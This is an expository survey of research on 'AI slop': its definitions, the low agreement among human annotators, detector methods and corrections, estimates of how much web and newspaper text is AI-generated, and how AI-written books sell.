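Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, doubt that anyone can draw a sharp line around slop. They list three features that typical examples share: the content looks competent but lacks substance, it took far less effort than the same thing would without AI, and producers can make it in bulk. The definitions compare as follows:

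| Source | Low quality | Volume | Lack of care | Unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | Yes | | | |
| Merriam-Webster | Yes | Usually | | |
| Oxford | Often seen as such | | | Often seen as such |
| Willison | | | Yes | Yes |
| Kommers and colleagues | Competent surface, little substance | Yes | Little effort | |

Willison's and Cambridge's definitions can disagree on ordinary cases. Suppose a hardware shop has a chatbot write 400 pages of sound plumbing advice, which nobody at the shop reads. The pages are slop by Willison's definition if nobody asked for them, but not by Cambridge's. Now suppose a man spends a weekend working on a birthday poem with a chatbot, reads every draft, and posts the dreadful result online. Cambridge's definition covers the poem, but Willison's doesn't.

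"Unwanted" also depends on the reader, so the same page can be slop to someone who finds it in search results and useful to someone who was looking for it. Li and Banks found this variation in 516 Reddit posts and comments that used the phrase "AI slop" between January 2023 and October 2025. The largest theme was defects in the content, with 305 items, but 68 items expressed enjoyment. One user praised a video of Donald Trump swimming in a fish tank as "high-quality AI Slop", while others said the videos they liked weren't slop.

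Li and Banks define slop as AI content that audiences contest, that has defects, and that platforms' systems encourage, so disagreement is part of their definition. Their evidence is mostly about videos and pictures, and they searched only for people who had used the term, so the evidence doesn't show how the wider public regards AI text.

### The argument about effort

Many critics object to slop because it breaks an unwritten bargain that writers spend more time on a text than their readers do. A columnist might spend six hours on an article that takes six minutes to read, sixty times as long as each reader spends. If someone produces an article of the same length with a 30-second prompt, each reader spends twelve times as long as the writer. In *That's AI Slop, You Bot!*, Miklian and Katsos (2026) describe how readers could once take fluent prose as a sign that someone had done some thinking,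 but no longer can because it now takes almost no effort to produce.

Readers can't see how long a text took to write, so they infer it from the wording, and they draw contradictory conclusions. In a survey reported in *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026), over 90% of respondents were confident that they could at least sometimes recognise AI text. Some cited flowery words and long sentences as signs of AI, while others cited plain words and short sentences. Some took mistakes as a sign of AI, and others took their absence as one. Respondents also guessed at the author's character, for example that the person didn't care enough to put effort into the conversation.

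Readers' guesses about whether AI wrote a text can hurt careful writers. Furze (2026), in *AI;DR*, argues that readers stop paying attention as soon as they see what they think is a sign of AI, however carefully the author worked. Furze cites a series of experiments at Cornell and Stanford in which researchers told participants that AI had written some of a set of Airbnb profiles, though people had written them all. Participants largely agreed on which profiles to suspect, and they trusted those profiles less.

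Miklian and Katsos studied public accusations of AI use in 25 million comments posted on Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News from 2023 to 2026. The share of accusations that used an insulting label rose more than tenfold on both sites, and "slop" made up 94% of those labels. Older insults for inauthentic posts, such as "shill", didn't rise in the same way, so the change wasn't just a general increase in suspicion. The features that distinguish AI text from human text did not predict which human comments drew accusations. Miklian and Katsos conclude that accusers are policing who belongs in a conversation more than they are detecting AI.

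That conclusion depends on correctly identifying which of the accused comments were written by people, and this is difficult on sites where anyone can paste in a chatbot's reply. But some accusations are certainly wrong. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes reviewers who used "AI-generated" simply to criticise generic or repetitive writing, in books that could not contain text from a language model.

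### Whether slop has a use

Kommers and colleagues argue that slop keeps spreading, even if it has little value, because people want more kinds of content than human writers and artists can afford to make. Suppose 40 people would each pay 50 cents for a story about a lighthouse keeper's goats. A writer who needs $200 for the work won't write it for $20, but a program can produce it for a cent. The 40 readers may be happy with a mediocre story because no better one exists. Low production costs also help an employee who has to file reports that nobody values, or a dictator who needs a constant supply of propaganda.

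They also argue that slop has aesthetic value, or at least that critics are in a poor position to deny it. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg attacked kitsch, by which he meant formulaic popular art for city crowds, such as Norman Rockwell's illustrations and the songs of Tin Pan Alley, New York's music publishing district. Rockwell now has a museum, and the songs are known as the Great American Songbook. People also use slop to express themselves, for instance by generating a picture of themselves walking on the moon.

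In 1545, less than a century after Gutenberg's Bible, the Swiss scholar Conrad Gessner complained of a harmful abundance of books. Victorian critics blamed juvenile crime on penny dreadfuls, the cheap serial stories that boys read. These examples are a useful warning against panic, but the comparison with AI text has limits. The printing press reduced the work of copying, but each new penny dreadful still took a writer's time, whereas language models reduce the work of writing. Rockwell and the songwriters are also remembered while a huge amount of other popular work is forgotten, so their reputation shows that critics can misjudge particular works, not that most of what critics disliked was good.

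The two sides are partly talking about different things. A reader can enjoy the goat story and still resent a colleague who sends a report without reading it, because the reader chose the story and has to deal with the report. This is a point in favour of Willison's definition, which also gives people who share AI text a clear task, reading it first. The definition doesn't specify how closely they should read, though, and LessWrong's moderators found that writers often overestimate how well they have checked a model's work. The definition also doesn't cover the "human slop" that one LessWrong essayist sees on library shelves, or the AI work that another finds too good.

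### Seven kinds of fault

Shaib and colleagues tried to turn the word into something researchers can measure in a text. They began by asking 19 people for a definition. Six worked on language technology, five were professional writers, and the rest worked in machine learning, engineering, linguistics and philosophy. Only 11 had met the word in connection with AI before. Nine mentioned irrelevance, seven factual errors and seven repetition. The researchers grouped the answers into seven codes under three themes:

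| Theme | Code | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Density | Many words that convey little |
| Information utility | Relevance | Material that doesn't serve the question or purpose |
| Information quality | Factuality | Errors, inventions and misleading claims |
| Information quality | Bias | A one-sided view, or no view where the text needs one |
| Style quality | Structure | Repetition and formulas |
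| Style quality | Coherence | Sentences or arguments that are hard to follow |
| Style quality | Tone | Unnatural, wordy or needlessly technical language, or the wrong voice |

In one of the guide's examples, someone asks how to run a faster marathon, and the reply says that running is good for the heart and mood, which is true but irrelevant. Another example, of unnatural language, is the sentence "The earthen area that formerly held the puddle was now dry."

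The researchers then hired professional copy-editors to apply the codes. Five took part in a pilot, and three of them did the main work after several rounds of discussion about the guide. Each of the three read 71 news articles from the study by Russell and colleagues, some written by people and some by AI, and 41 short AI answers to real search queries. The articles averaged 871 words and the answers 55. For each text, an editor first decided whether it was slop, then highlighted the faulty passages and assigned one or more codes to each. To measure agreement, the researchers had all three read the same 45 articles and 10 answers.

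### Agreement on passages but not on texts

Agreement on passages is measured as the share of one editor's highlighted text that another editor also highlighted. If one editor marks 200 characters of a paragraph and another marks 160 of those characters, the share is 0.80. The three pairs of editors scored 0.80, 0.64 and 0.67.

These scores overstate agreement because the method gives a perfect 1 wherever neither editor highlights anything and doesn't subtract the overlap expected by chance. An editor who marks nearly everything will cover most of what anyone else marks. One of the three marked 12.6 passages per article, compared with 5.9 and 3.7 for the other two.

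The verdicts on whole texts need a different measure, because two people who label texts at random will often agree. Researchers correct for this by working out how much agreement to expect from chance and then calculating how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judges covered:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both use this formula but estimate chance agreement differently. Suppose two editors read 100 articles and each calls 36 of them slop, which was the average rate in the study. They agree that 13 articles are slop and that 41 are not, so they agree on 54. For kappa, chance agreement is how often they would agree if each called 36% of articles slop at random: 0.36 × 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.64, or about 54%. That matches their actual agreement, so kappa is about 0.

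Gwet's AC1 assumes that judges guess only on texts they find hard, and that a lopsided split between the labels means few texts were hard. With two labels, chance agreement is 2 × 0.36 × 0.64, or about 46%. AC1 is then (0.54 − 0.46) ÷ (1 − 0.46), or 0.15.

Kappa and AC1 can differ far more when one label is rare. If each editor calls just 10 of the 100 articles slop and only two of these are the same, they agree on 84 articles, but kappa is 0.11 and AC1 is 0.80. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a similar gap among scientists who judged whether the points in human peer reviews were correct. They agreed 84.7% of the time, which gave a kappa of 0.12 and an AC1 of 0.81. AC1 was high because they agreed that most points were correct, and kappa was low because they rarely picked out the same incorrect points.

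For the three pairs of copy-editors, AC1 was 0.07, 0.21 and 0.16, and kappa was −0.12, 0.11 and 0.01. Shaib and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the slop label being uncommon, but at 36% it wasn't rare enough to make much difference, and AC1 was low too. Agreement was better on the news articles alone, where AC1 ranged from 0.12 to 0.42. With only 45 shared articles, a few changed verdicts would move these figures noticeably.

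The two annotators whose highlighting overlapped most, at 0.80, agreed least about which texts were slop. For example, two editors can mark the same three padded paragraphs and still disagree about whether the article is slop or a decent article that needs cutting. The guide defined what counts as a fault but not how many faults make a text slop. The annotators also gave their verdicts before marking the passages, so the verdicts may have reflected a first impression.

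Agreement varied by type of fault. AC1 was 0.75 for factual errors and 0.73 for bias, but 0.24 for relevance and tone and 0.15 for structure. An editor can look up a fact, but deciding whether a paragraph on ancient Rome belongs in an article about surgery is partly a matter of taste.

### What predicts the verdict

Editors were more likely to judge a text to be slop if it had more highlighted passages, with a correlation of 0.63. Some of that correlation comes from the procedure, because editors were instructed to highlight passages in texts they judged to be slop, though they could also highlight passages in other texts.

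Shaib and colleagues then used a statistical model to see which codes were associated with a slop verdict. All seven were, and relevance, density and tone had the strongest links. Coherence and bias also mattered in news articles. In the short answers, factuality and structure were the strongest predictors, as one would expect, since a 55-word answer has little room for padding but is useless if it is wrong.

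The editors also had different priorities. One reacted to thin, irrelevant, inaccurate or biased content. For another, only density reliably predicted the verdict. None of the codes reliably predicted the third editor's verdicts. Wordiness with little content came closest to a shared criterion. Relevance was the strongest predictor overall, but it was among the codes on which the editors agreed least.

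### Software as a judge

A reliable automatic measure would let researchers test far more texts than three editors can read. Shaib and colleagues tried word counts, readability formulas, measures of repetition and features of sentence structure. Sentence structure alone worked best, with an AUROC of 0.64 (±0.06) in one kind of model and 0.68 (±0.09) in another. Both results are only modestly above the 0.5 expected from guessing. No dependable automatic measures exist for relevance or coherence, so editors had to judge them by reading.

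Language models did no better. The researchers gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini the editors' guide and asked whether each text was slop. The models labeled 8%, 3% and 7% of the texts as slop, compared with about a third for the editors. The editors agreed with 38% of GPT-5's slop labels, barely more than if it had picked texts at random. GPT-5 found only 12% of the texts that the editors had called slop. All three models' kappas with the editors were close to 0.

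The editors' kappas with one another were also close to 0. If GPT-5 were counted as a fourth editor, it would stand out only for its leniency. No software can match a panel of editors who disagree with one another, so the test results reflect the label as much as the models.

GPT-5 failed more clearly at finding the passages that editors had highlighted. Only 14% of the characters it highlighted matched the editors' highlighting, and it found 11% of what they had highlighted. Showing it five marked examples didn't help. Qwen-7B, a much smaller model that the researchers trained further on marked texts, reached 32% and 30%. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about one code at a time, it found faults in 80% of the articles, close to the editors' 82%, but it mostly highlighted different words. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

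### Slop at work

"Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks finished but doesn't do the job, such as a report that the recipient has to redo. Kate Niederhoffer, Jeffrey Hancock and others introduced many readers to the term in a September 2025 Harvard Business Review article, *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*. Of the 1,150 full-time American workers they surveyed, 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month. Recipients said each instance took just under two hours to deal with, on average.

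A survey like this can show that many workers feel burdened by colleagues' AI use and think differently of those colleagues as a result. It is weaker evidence of how much workslop exists. Recipients had to guess whether AI had written a document, which most readers do poorly, and a worker who thinks of AI text as sloppy may blame AI for any bad report. The survey also has no figure for how much time people spent on dull and useless reports before chatbots.

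The survey cannot establish the title's claim about productivity. The two hours are the recipients' estimates, and they leave out any time the sender saved. If a sender saves three hours and a colleague spends two extra hours as a result, the company gains an hour. To measure the effect on productivity, a company could randomly assign some teams to use AI for their reports and record how long the whole task takes, including the time recipients spend fixing the reports.

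### Text, making and distribution

If slop is a property of the text, judges who don't know where a text came from should be able to recognise it. Testing this would require human and AI texts on the same subjects, and the judges would have to agree with one another well above chance. The study by Shaib and colleagues suggests judges can agree on some faults, such as errors, but not yet on the overall label. Replacing the yes-or-no question of whether a text is slop with a count of faults or a scale would probably help.

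*Science or Slop?* (2026) defines slop in research papers as a set of specific defects. Measures of these defects identified AI-generated papers more accurately than detectors that use the full text. Among human-written papers, those that reviewers rated more highly also had lower slop scores. So specific defects can be related to both AI authorship and quality, at least in a field where reviewers share some standards.

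If slop depends on how someone made the text, readers can't identify it from the text alone. Researchers would need a record of the prompts, the time spent and the changes made. To test Willison's definition, they could ask people who had just shared a document a few questions about what it says, since someone who can't answer probably hasn't read it. Readers' impressions can't replace this evidence, as the Airbnb profiles showed.

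If slop depends on distribution, researchers have to look at collections of texts and at who receives them. A chatbot's summary of Lisbon's tram routes may be useful to the person who asked for it. If someone posts the same summary on 500 websites to attract advertising, each copy is just as accurate, but together they make it harder to find what a resident of Lisbon wrote. Many Reddit users in the study by Li and Banks complained about this kind of repetition, including feeds full of near-identical videos that kept coming back after they had clicked "not interested".

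In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) measure how much a model repeats itself, which is one cause of such monotony. They had 18 models complete 112 writing tasks, such as emails and social media posts, up to ten times each. One of their four measures is how often a model's ten attempts at a task begin with the same five words. If six of the ten do, the score is (0.6 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1), or about 56 out of 100. They subtract 0.1 because each opening would account for a tenth of the attempts even if all ten were different. Mistral Large scored 91 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 25. Many of the repeated openings in emails were greetings to a named person, but removing greetings and headings lowered Mistral Large's score by only about a point.

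The other three measures are excess length, uniform paragraphs, and stock phrases and punctuation. The models' average ranking across all four had almost no relation to visitors' votes on which of two outputs was sloppier (a correlation of −0.12, with a margin of error wide enough to include a moderate link in either direction). The votes were too few and too noisy to separate most of the models. Visitors also saw only one output from each model at a time, which hides repetition between outputs.

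Even a perfect measure of repetition would cover only the supply of text. A million AI pages waste no reader's time if nobody opens them, so someone studying distribution would also need to know how many copies reached people and how many of those people had asked for them.

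## How much AI-generated text is online

Researchers estimate how much online text is AI-generated by running a sample of web pages through a detector (software that predicts whether AI wrote a text) and adjusting the result for the detector's mistakes. The adjustment can change the answer a great deal.

### How detectors work

The largest count, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), covers 5.1 million web pages and uses two detectors that work in different ways. One of them, Open Pangram, is a classifier that the company Pangram built by further training a small language model on labelled examples of human, AI-edited and AI-generated text. It gives each text a score from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and the user decides how high the score must be for a text to be flagged.

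A classifier may not recognise text unlike its training examples. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangram's commercial version detected text by models from GPT-3.5 onwards but missed text by two older models that predate chatbots.

Binoculars needs no labelled examples. It measures how predictable a text is to language models, since chatbots tend to use likely words more than people do. The surprise of a word is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. After "The soup was", the surprise is 0.51 for "cold", which had a probability of 60%, and 3.00 for "grey", which had 5%. If words came up as often as the model predicts, the average surprise would be 1.03. Binoculars divides the actual surprise by this expected surprise, so "cold" scores 0.5 and "grey" 2.9. It does this for a whole passage, using one model to measure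 the surprise and a closely related one to predict how often each word would come up, and flags passages with low scores. The division adjusts for subjects that make the next word hard to guess, whoever is writing.

Open Pangram and Binoculars each caught 72–73% of the AI-generated texts in a standard English test set. On essays and scientific texts co-written by people and a language model, Open Pangram caught 94% and Binoculars only 34%. In other languages, they caught 36% and 15%, respectively. Detection is also unreliable for very short texts, so counts of web text usually leave out short posts and comments. Dolezal and colleagues found that among texts of up to ten words, Binoculars caught 61.6% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 35% of human ones.

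### Correcting a count for the detector's mistakes

Sensitivity is the share of AI texts that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of human texts that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged share of a sample has two parts, the AI pages that the detector caught and the human pages that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

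Solving this for the true share gives a formula that statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% flags 12% of a sample of web pages. The true share of AI-generated pages is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.75, or about 9.3%. Out of 1,000 pages, AI wrote about 93, and the detector flags 75 of them. It also flags 45 of the 907 human pages, for a total of 120. If it had flagged 5% of the sample, the estimated share would be zero, because it flags 5% of human pages by mistake.

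With these error rates, the raw count is too high when the true share is below 20% and too low when it is above. At 20%, the missed AI pages and the wrongly flagged human pages cancel out. When AI text is rare, the corrected estimate depends heavily on specificity. The raw 12% would be corrected to 11.7% if the specificity were 97% instead of 95%, and to 2.9% if it were 90%.

### A quarter of web pages

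Visokay and colleagues needed these error rates for ordinary web pages. They took their pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that scans the public web about once a month, and used 71 scans from January 2019 to August 2026. They included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), which made up about 58% of the archive's captures.

To estimate false positives, the researchers used the 30 scans from before 2022, when there was so little AI text online that nearly every flag had to be a mistake. They had set Open Pangram to flag 1% of the human texts in a test set, but it flagged 4.5% of the early English-only pages and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. The false flags clustered on particular sites, so page templates may have triggered them. The researchers also ran 20,100 of the early pages through Pangram 4, a newer commercial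 version. It flagged only two, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. This supports treating the early flags as mistakes.

Sensitivity was harder to estimate because nobody has a labelled set of AI pages from the web. The researchers instead used collections of known AI texts, leaving out one that overlapped with Open Pangram's training data. Including it would have raised the detector's measured sensitivity on English AI text from 72.5% to 89.9% and made the final estimate about a fifth too low.

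A statistical model then estimates the detectors' error rates and the share of AI text together. It uses separate values for different kinds of page and allows the detectors' accuracy to change once after 2021. It estimates that 23.6% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since then.

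The true uncertainty is wider than that interval, because a rise in flagged pages can mean that there is more AI text or that the detector has begun to flag more human pages, and the data can't fully separate the two. In 15 versions of the model that allowed for both, the estimate stayed between 22.3% and 24.2%. But in a smaller trial that let specificity drift from scan to scan, the estimate for the end of the series ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift the researchers allowed.

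The estimate also relies mainly on Open Pangram. In the latest scans, Binoculars flagged only 8–13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged, and according to the statistical model it is barely better than guessing on web pages, so it adds little as a check on Open Pangram.

### Where AI text is most common

The share varies widely between kinds of page, according to the estimates by Visokay and colleagues for August 2026:

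| Kind of page | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| On the most-linked sites | 11.6% |
| On the least-linked sites | 27.5% |
| .com address | 29.5% |
| .org address | 14.6% |
| .edu address | 6.1% |
| .gov address | 5.8% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |

The researchers ranked sites by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to a site and how important those sites are. The top tier includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, while the two lowest include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The two lowest tiers hold about 70% of the pages and account for 79% of the increase in AI text since December 2021. Most of that increase came from AI text becoming more common within those tiers rather than from growth in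 their share of the web.

The gap between well-linked and little-linked sites hardly changed when the researchers gave each tier the same mix of languages, lengths and address types. The gap between English and other languages is less certain. Open Pangram caught only 36% of AI texts in other languages, so the estimate counts each one it finds as nearly three. Across the 15 versions of the model, the AI share of pages without English ranged from 13.3% to 18.4%. The comparison by length assumes that the detectors catch AI text equally well on short and long pages. If they miss more on short pages, the real difference is smaller.

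### Why other counts give other answers

Four other counts range from 9% to 50%. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English pages from July 2026. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing company Graphite, estimates that about 50% of new English articles are mostly AI-generated. Dolezal and colleagues studied pages newly added to the Internet Archive, and *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examined 186,507 newspaper articles.

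| Study | What it counted | What counts as AI text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Existing pages in all languages, August 2026 | Generated or edited | 23.6% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Existing English pages, July 2026 | Generated or substantially edited | 10% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, mid-2025 | Generated or assisted | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Mostly AI | 49.9% |
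| Russell and colleagues | American newspaper articles, summer 2025 | Generated or partly generated | 9.1% |

The biggest reason the estimates differ is that some researchers counted new pages and others counted everything online. Pages can stay up for decades, so a scan of the whole web includes many that are older than ChatGPT. According to the methodology for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, the AI-generated share in the July 2026 sample was 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Only 10–15% of pages carry a date, and they aren't a random selection.

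AI's share of all web pages can keep rising even when its share of new pages doesn't. Suppose a website has 100 pages, 10 of them by AI, and adds 20 a year, half of them by AI. AI's share of the whole site is 17% after one year, 21% after two and 25% after three. This is roughly how Graphite's results can fit with those of Visokay and colleagues. Graphite found that AI's share of new articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release, and has been close to 50% since early 2025.

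But in the example the yearly increase shrinks from 7 points to 5 and then 4, while Visokay and colleagues found that growth had nearly doubled. A plateau in new articles can't explain that. AI text may have spread faster through shop and company pages, which Graphite left out. Text from newer models may also be harder for Graphite's three detectors to recognise, which could make growth look like a plateau. Graphite tested for this with 2,000 articles by each of three recent models, and each detector missed under 2% on average. It didn't test articles that AI had drafted and a person had rewritten.

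Pew's figure is lower even when the comparison is limited to English. Both teams used Common Crawl and Open Pangram, but Bestvater and colleagues found AI text on 10% of English pages, while Visokay and colleagues found it on 32.8% of English-only pages. Part of the gap arises because Visokay and colleagues excluded login screens, menus and other pages with little text. They calculate that the same detector would flag 13–19% of all English captures. Their flagging threshold was probably also looser, since it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, while Pew's flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Pew also didn't correct its count for AI pages that the detector missed.

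Dolezal and colleagues may have reported a higher figure because they took one page from each site, so small sites counted as much as large ones. Visokay and colleagues found AI text most often on small sites.

Estimates also depend on what counts as AI-generated. Graphite counts an article only when more than half of it is AI-generated, while most other estimates include human text that a model has edited. The amount of editing that triggers a flag varies by detector. In one test set, Open Pangram flagged at least a quarter of the texts in which a model had written less than a quarter of the words, while Binoculars flagged fewer than half of those in which a model had written more than three-quarters. Neither detector can show whether a writer used a chatbot only for an outline, a practice that Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) gives as a reason counts are still messy.

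All five counts use some version of Pangram, so its mistakes could affect all of them. Bestvater and colleagues also counted words and punctuation, which doesn't require a detector. On pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the use of words that AI favours, such as "delve" and "pivotal", rose from 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 21 later that year and 26 in early 2026. Em dashes stayed between 4 and 6 until early 2025, then reached 11. These increases support the upward trend but can't show what share of pages is AI-generated, because people also use dashes and words like "pivotal".

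### AI in American newspapers

Russell and colleagues collected articles from the websites of 1,528 newspapers between June and September 2025. The detector Pangram labelled 5.2% of them as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing. In a study by other researchers, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.08% of human texts, so false positives can explain very little of the total. Two members of Russell's team developed Pangram, but the team also ran a rival detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 of the articles. GPTZero gave the same label to 98.4% of the articles Pangram had labelled human and 78.4% of those it had labelled AI-generated.

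As on the wider web, the share was lower at large, well-known publications. Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Local papers with few reporters may well rely on AI more. Rates also varied by owner, with more than 15% of articles flagged at the chains Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media and less than 1% at Hearst. At the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal, Pangram flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles. Many of the flagged opinion pieces were by prominent guest writers.

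Pangram flagged 31.0% of articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, compared with 8.0% of those in English, which is the opposite of the pattern on the web. Machine translation of human articles seems an unlikely cause, because Pangram's scores mostly went down when GPT-4.1 translated 300 English articles into 12 languages. Local papers that publish in two languages may use AI more. The web estimates may also miss some AI text in other languages because Open Pangram is weaker outside English.

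The researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand, and only seven disclosed any use of AI.

### Quality, meaning and readers

A count of AI pages doesn't measure how good they are. In the newspaper audit, 41% of articles labelled AI-generated contained invented claims, making them 8.2 times as likely to do so as articles labelled human. But Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the share of AI text in a month's new web pages and the share of factual claims that were false. The newspaper audit compared articles directly, while Dolezal and colleagues compared about 33 months, which could easily miss a modest effect.

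Dolezal and colleagues found less variety of meaning among AI pages than among other pages. The average similarity between two pages, measured with embeddings, was 0.070 for AI pages and 0.053 for others. The AI figure is a third higher, but both are close to zero because most pairs of web pages are unrelated. The difference may also arise because AI pages cover a narrower range of subjects, such as product guides, without being more alike on any one subject. AI pages also had a higher average score for positive tone, 0.70 against 0.34.

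Among the Americans surveyed, 83% leaned towards agreeing that individual writing styles are giving way to a uniform voice. The web data showed no significant link between AI text and uniform style, but the researchers measured style by how many three-letter sequences two pages shared, which would miss most habits of grammar. Using a measure designed for style, *emb-diversity* found AI essays far more uniform than human ones.

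A count of AI-generated pages can't show whether anyone means what is written on them. A price list that a dog walker tidied up with a chatbot counts the same as a page that a program filled with invented reviews.

Readers also don't visit pages at random. Visokay and colleagues estimate that someone who followed links at random would spend about 30% of their time on the most-linked sites, where AI text is rarest. Combining their figures for each tier suggests that this person would find AI text on 16% to 21% of pages, rather than 24%. Real people arrive through search engines, apps and bookmarks, so the share they see could be quite different.

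Studies disagree about how common AI text is in search results. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) searched Bing for the titles of 2,000 how-to articles and classified whole websites, a method that *DeGenTWeb* (2026) develops further. About 10% of the sites in the results consisted mainly of AI text, compared with 4.3% of sites in a random sample, and the AI sites ranked no lower than the others. AI text may be more common in how-to guides than in writing on other subjects. Graphite reports that AI articles largely don't appear in Google's results or in ChatGPT's answers. It didn't measure how many people visit them, but suspects they get less traffic than articles by people.

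## Sales and reviews of AI-written books

Researchers rarely know how many people visit an AI-generated web page, but a book sold online has a record of sales, ratings and reviews. Sales show how people spend their own money, which can differ from what they say they prefer. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, people said they preferred human work but spent just as much on a story when they thought AI had written it.

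A sale is only indirect evidence about the writing, because people buy a book before reading it, based on its cover, description, customer ratings and a short preview. Price matters too, since a reader may take a chance on a dull novel at 99 cents but not at $12. Members of Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, pay a flat fee to borrow books, so a bad choice wastes only their time.

Sales also depend on how often an author publishes. According to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026), the romance novelist Coral Hart told the Guardian that the algorithm favours people who can produce a new book at least once a month. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Hart released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies, or about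 250 per book.

### Three times as many new books

The economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that the number of new English-language ebooks on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month in 2020 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. They ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of these books through the detector Pangram and counted a book as AI if Pangram flagged any part of its preview. By that measure, AI books made up 23% of releases in 2023 and 53% in 2025.

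Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales figures for these books, so they used the number of customer ratings instead. In a separate set of ebooks, the correlation between ratings and estimated sales reached 0.6 about seven months after publication, which is good enough for comparing thousands of books but not for judging one. AI books received 61% fewer ratings than human books from the same category and month, adjusted for time on sale. AI books also had a lower average score, 4.22 stars against 4.46, although they cost about half as much.

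Most of this gap comes from who uses AI. Among authors who began publishing after 2022, more than 40% of releases contained AI text, compared with about 10% among established authors. Established authors were also more likely to use it if their earlier books had done badly. In a second sample, AI books from 2023 had 89% fewer ratings than human ones, but only 35% fewer when Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author. For 2025 releases, the gaps were 78% and 29%. Even the smaller gap may not be entirely due to AI, since authors might save their best ideas for the books they write themselves.

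Readers can benefit from AI-written books even if most are unpopular, as long as a few are worth having. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated consumer surplus, the value that buyers get beyond what they pay. Their model infers each book's appeal from its ratings, then compares a year's new releases with and without the AI books. The AI books raised the estimated surplus by 0.4% in 2023 and 7% in 2025, though the 2025 figure ranges from 3% to 10% depending on how readily the model assumes readers swap one book for another. The gain came from the middle of the market, as the 200 most popular new books in each category each month were no more popular than before.

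Conversable Economist's *How Is AI Affecting the Quantity and Quality of New Books* (2026) points out that many of the books people buy are middling anyway. The blogger reads many mysteries and thinks AI could have improved some of them.

### AI novels among the best sellers

Chakrabarty, Liu and two colleagues looked at a narrower market with better data. Three of the four had also run the experiment that compared AI with writers from MFA programmes. They sampled 14,419 self-published genre novels, such as romances and thrillers, released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. A major publisher supplied daily sales figures up to June 2026. The researchers ran the full text of each book through Pangram and grouped the books by the share of passages it flagged. The table covers each book's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale:

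| Text flagged as AI | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue | Share of the top-selling 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 17% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

A novel in the bottom row sold about half as many copies on average as one in the top row, based on dividing each group's share of copies by its share of books. The AI books brought in only about 8% less per copy, so price explains little of their performance here. Sales were even weaker for books with more AI text. Those with over half their text flagged made up 15.0% of titles but 7.9% of sales.

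The true gap in appeal could be larger or smaller. The researchers left out books that had never reached Amazon's top 1.5 million, which probably removed many failed AI novels. But AI books were more common in later years, when the average new book earned less, so pooling the years makes AI books look worse.

Even so, the share of sales going to books with more than 25% AI text rose from near zero in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. This figure is higher than the table's 12.1% because it covers all sales in the latest quarter, when there were many more AI books. The share could have grown just because more AI books were published, without any one book becoming more popular. Still, the highest-earning AI novel took in $643,000 from 80,431 copies in its first year, before Amazon's commission, and the highest-earning author name brought in $1.7 million from only eight AI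 titles.

Only 311 of the 824 author names with at least one AI book published more per month afterwards. Of the 385 that released more AI books, 287 published more per month, but an increase is likely among names selected because they kept publishing. One person, like Hart, can also use several pen names, so the figures understate how much the busiest producers publish and earn.

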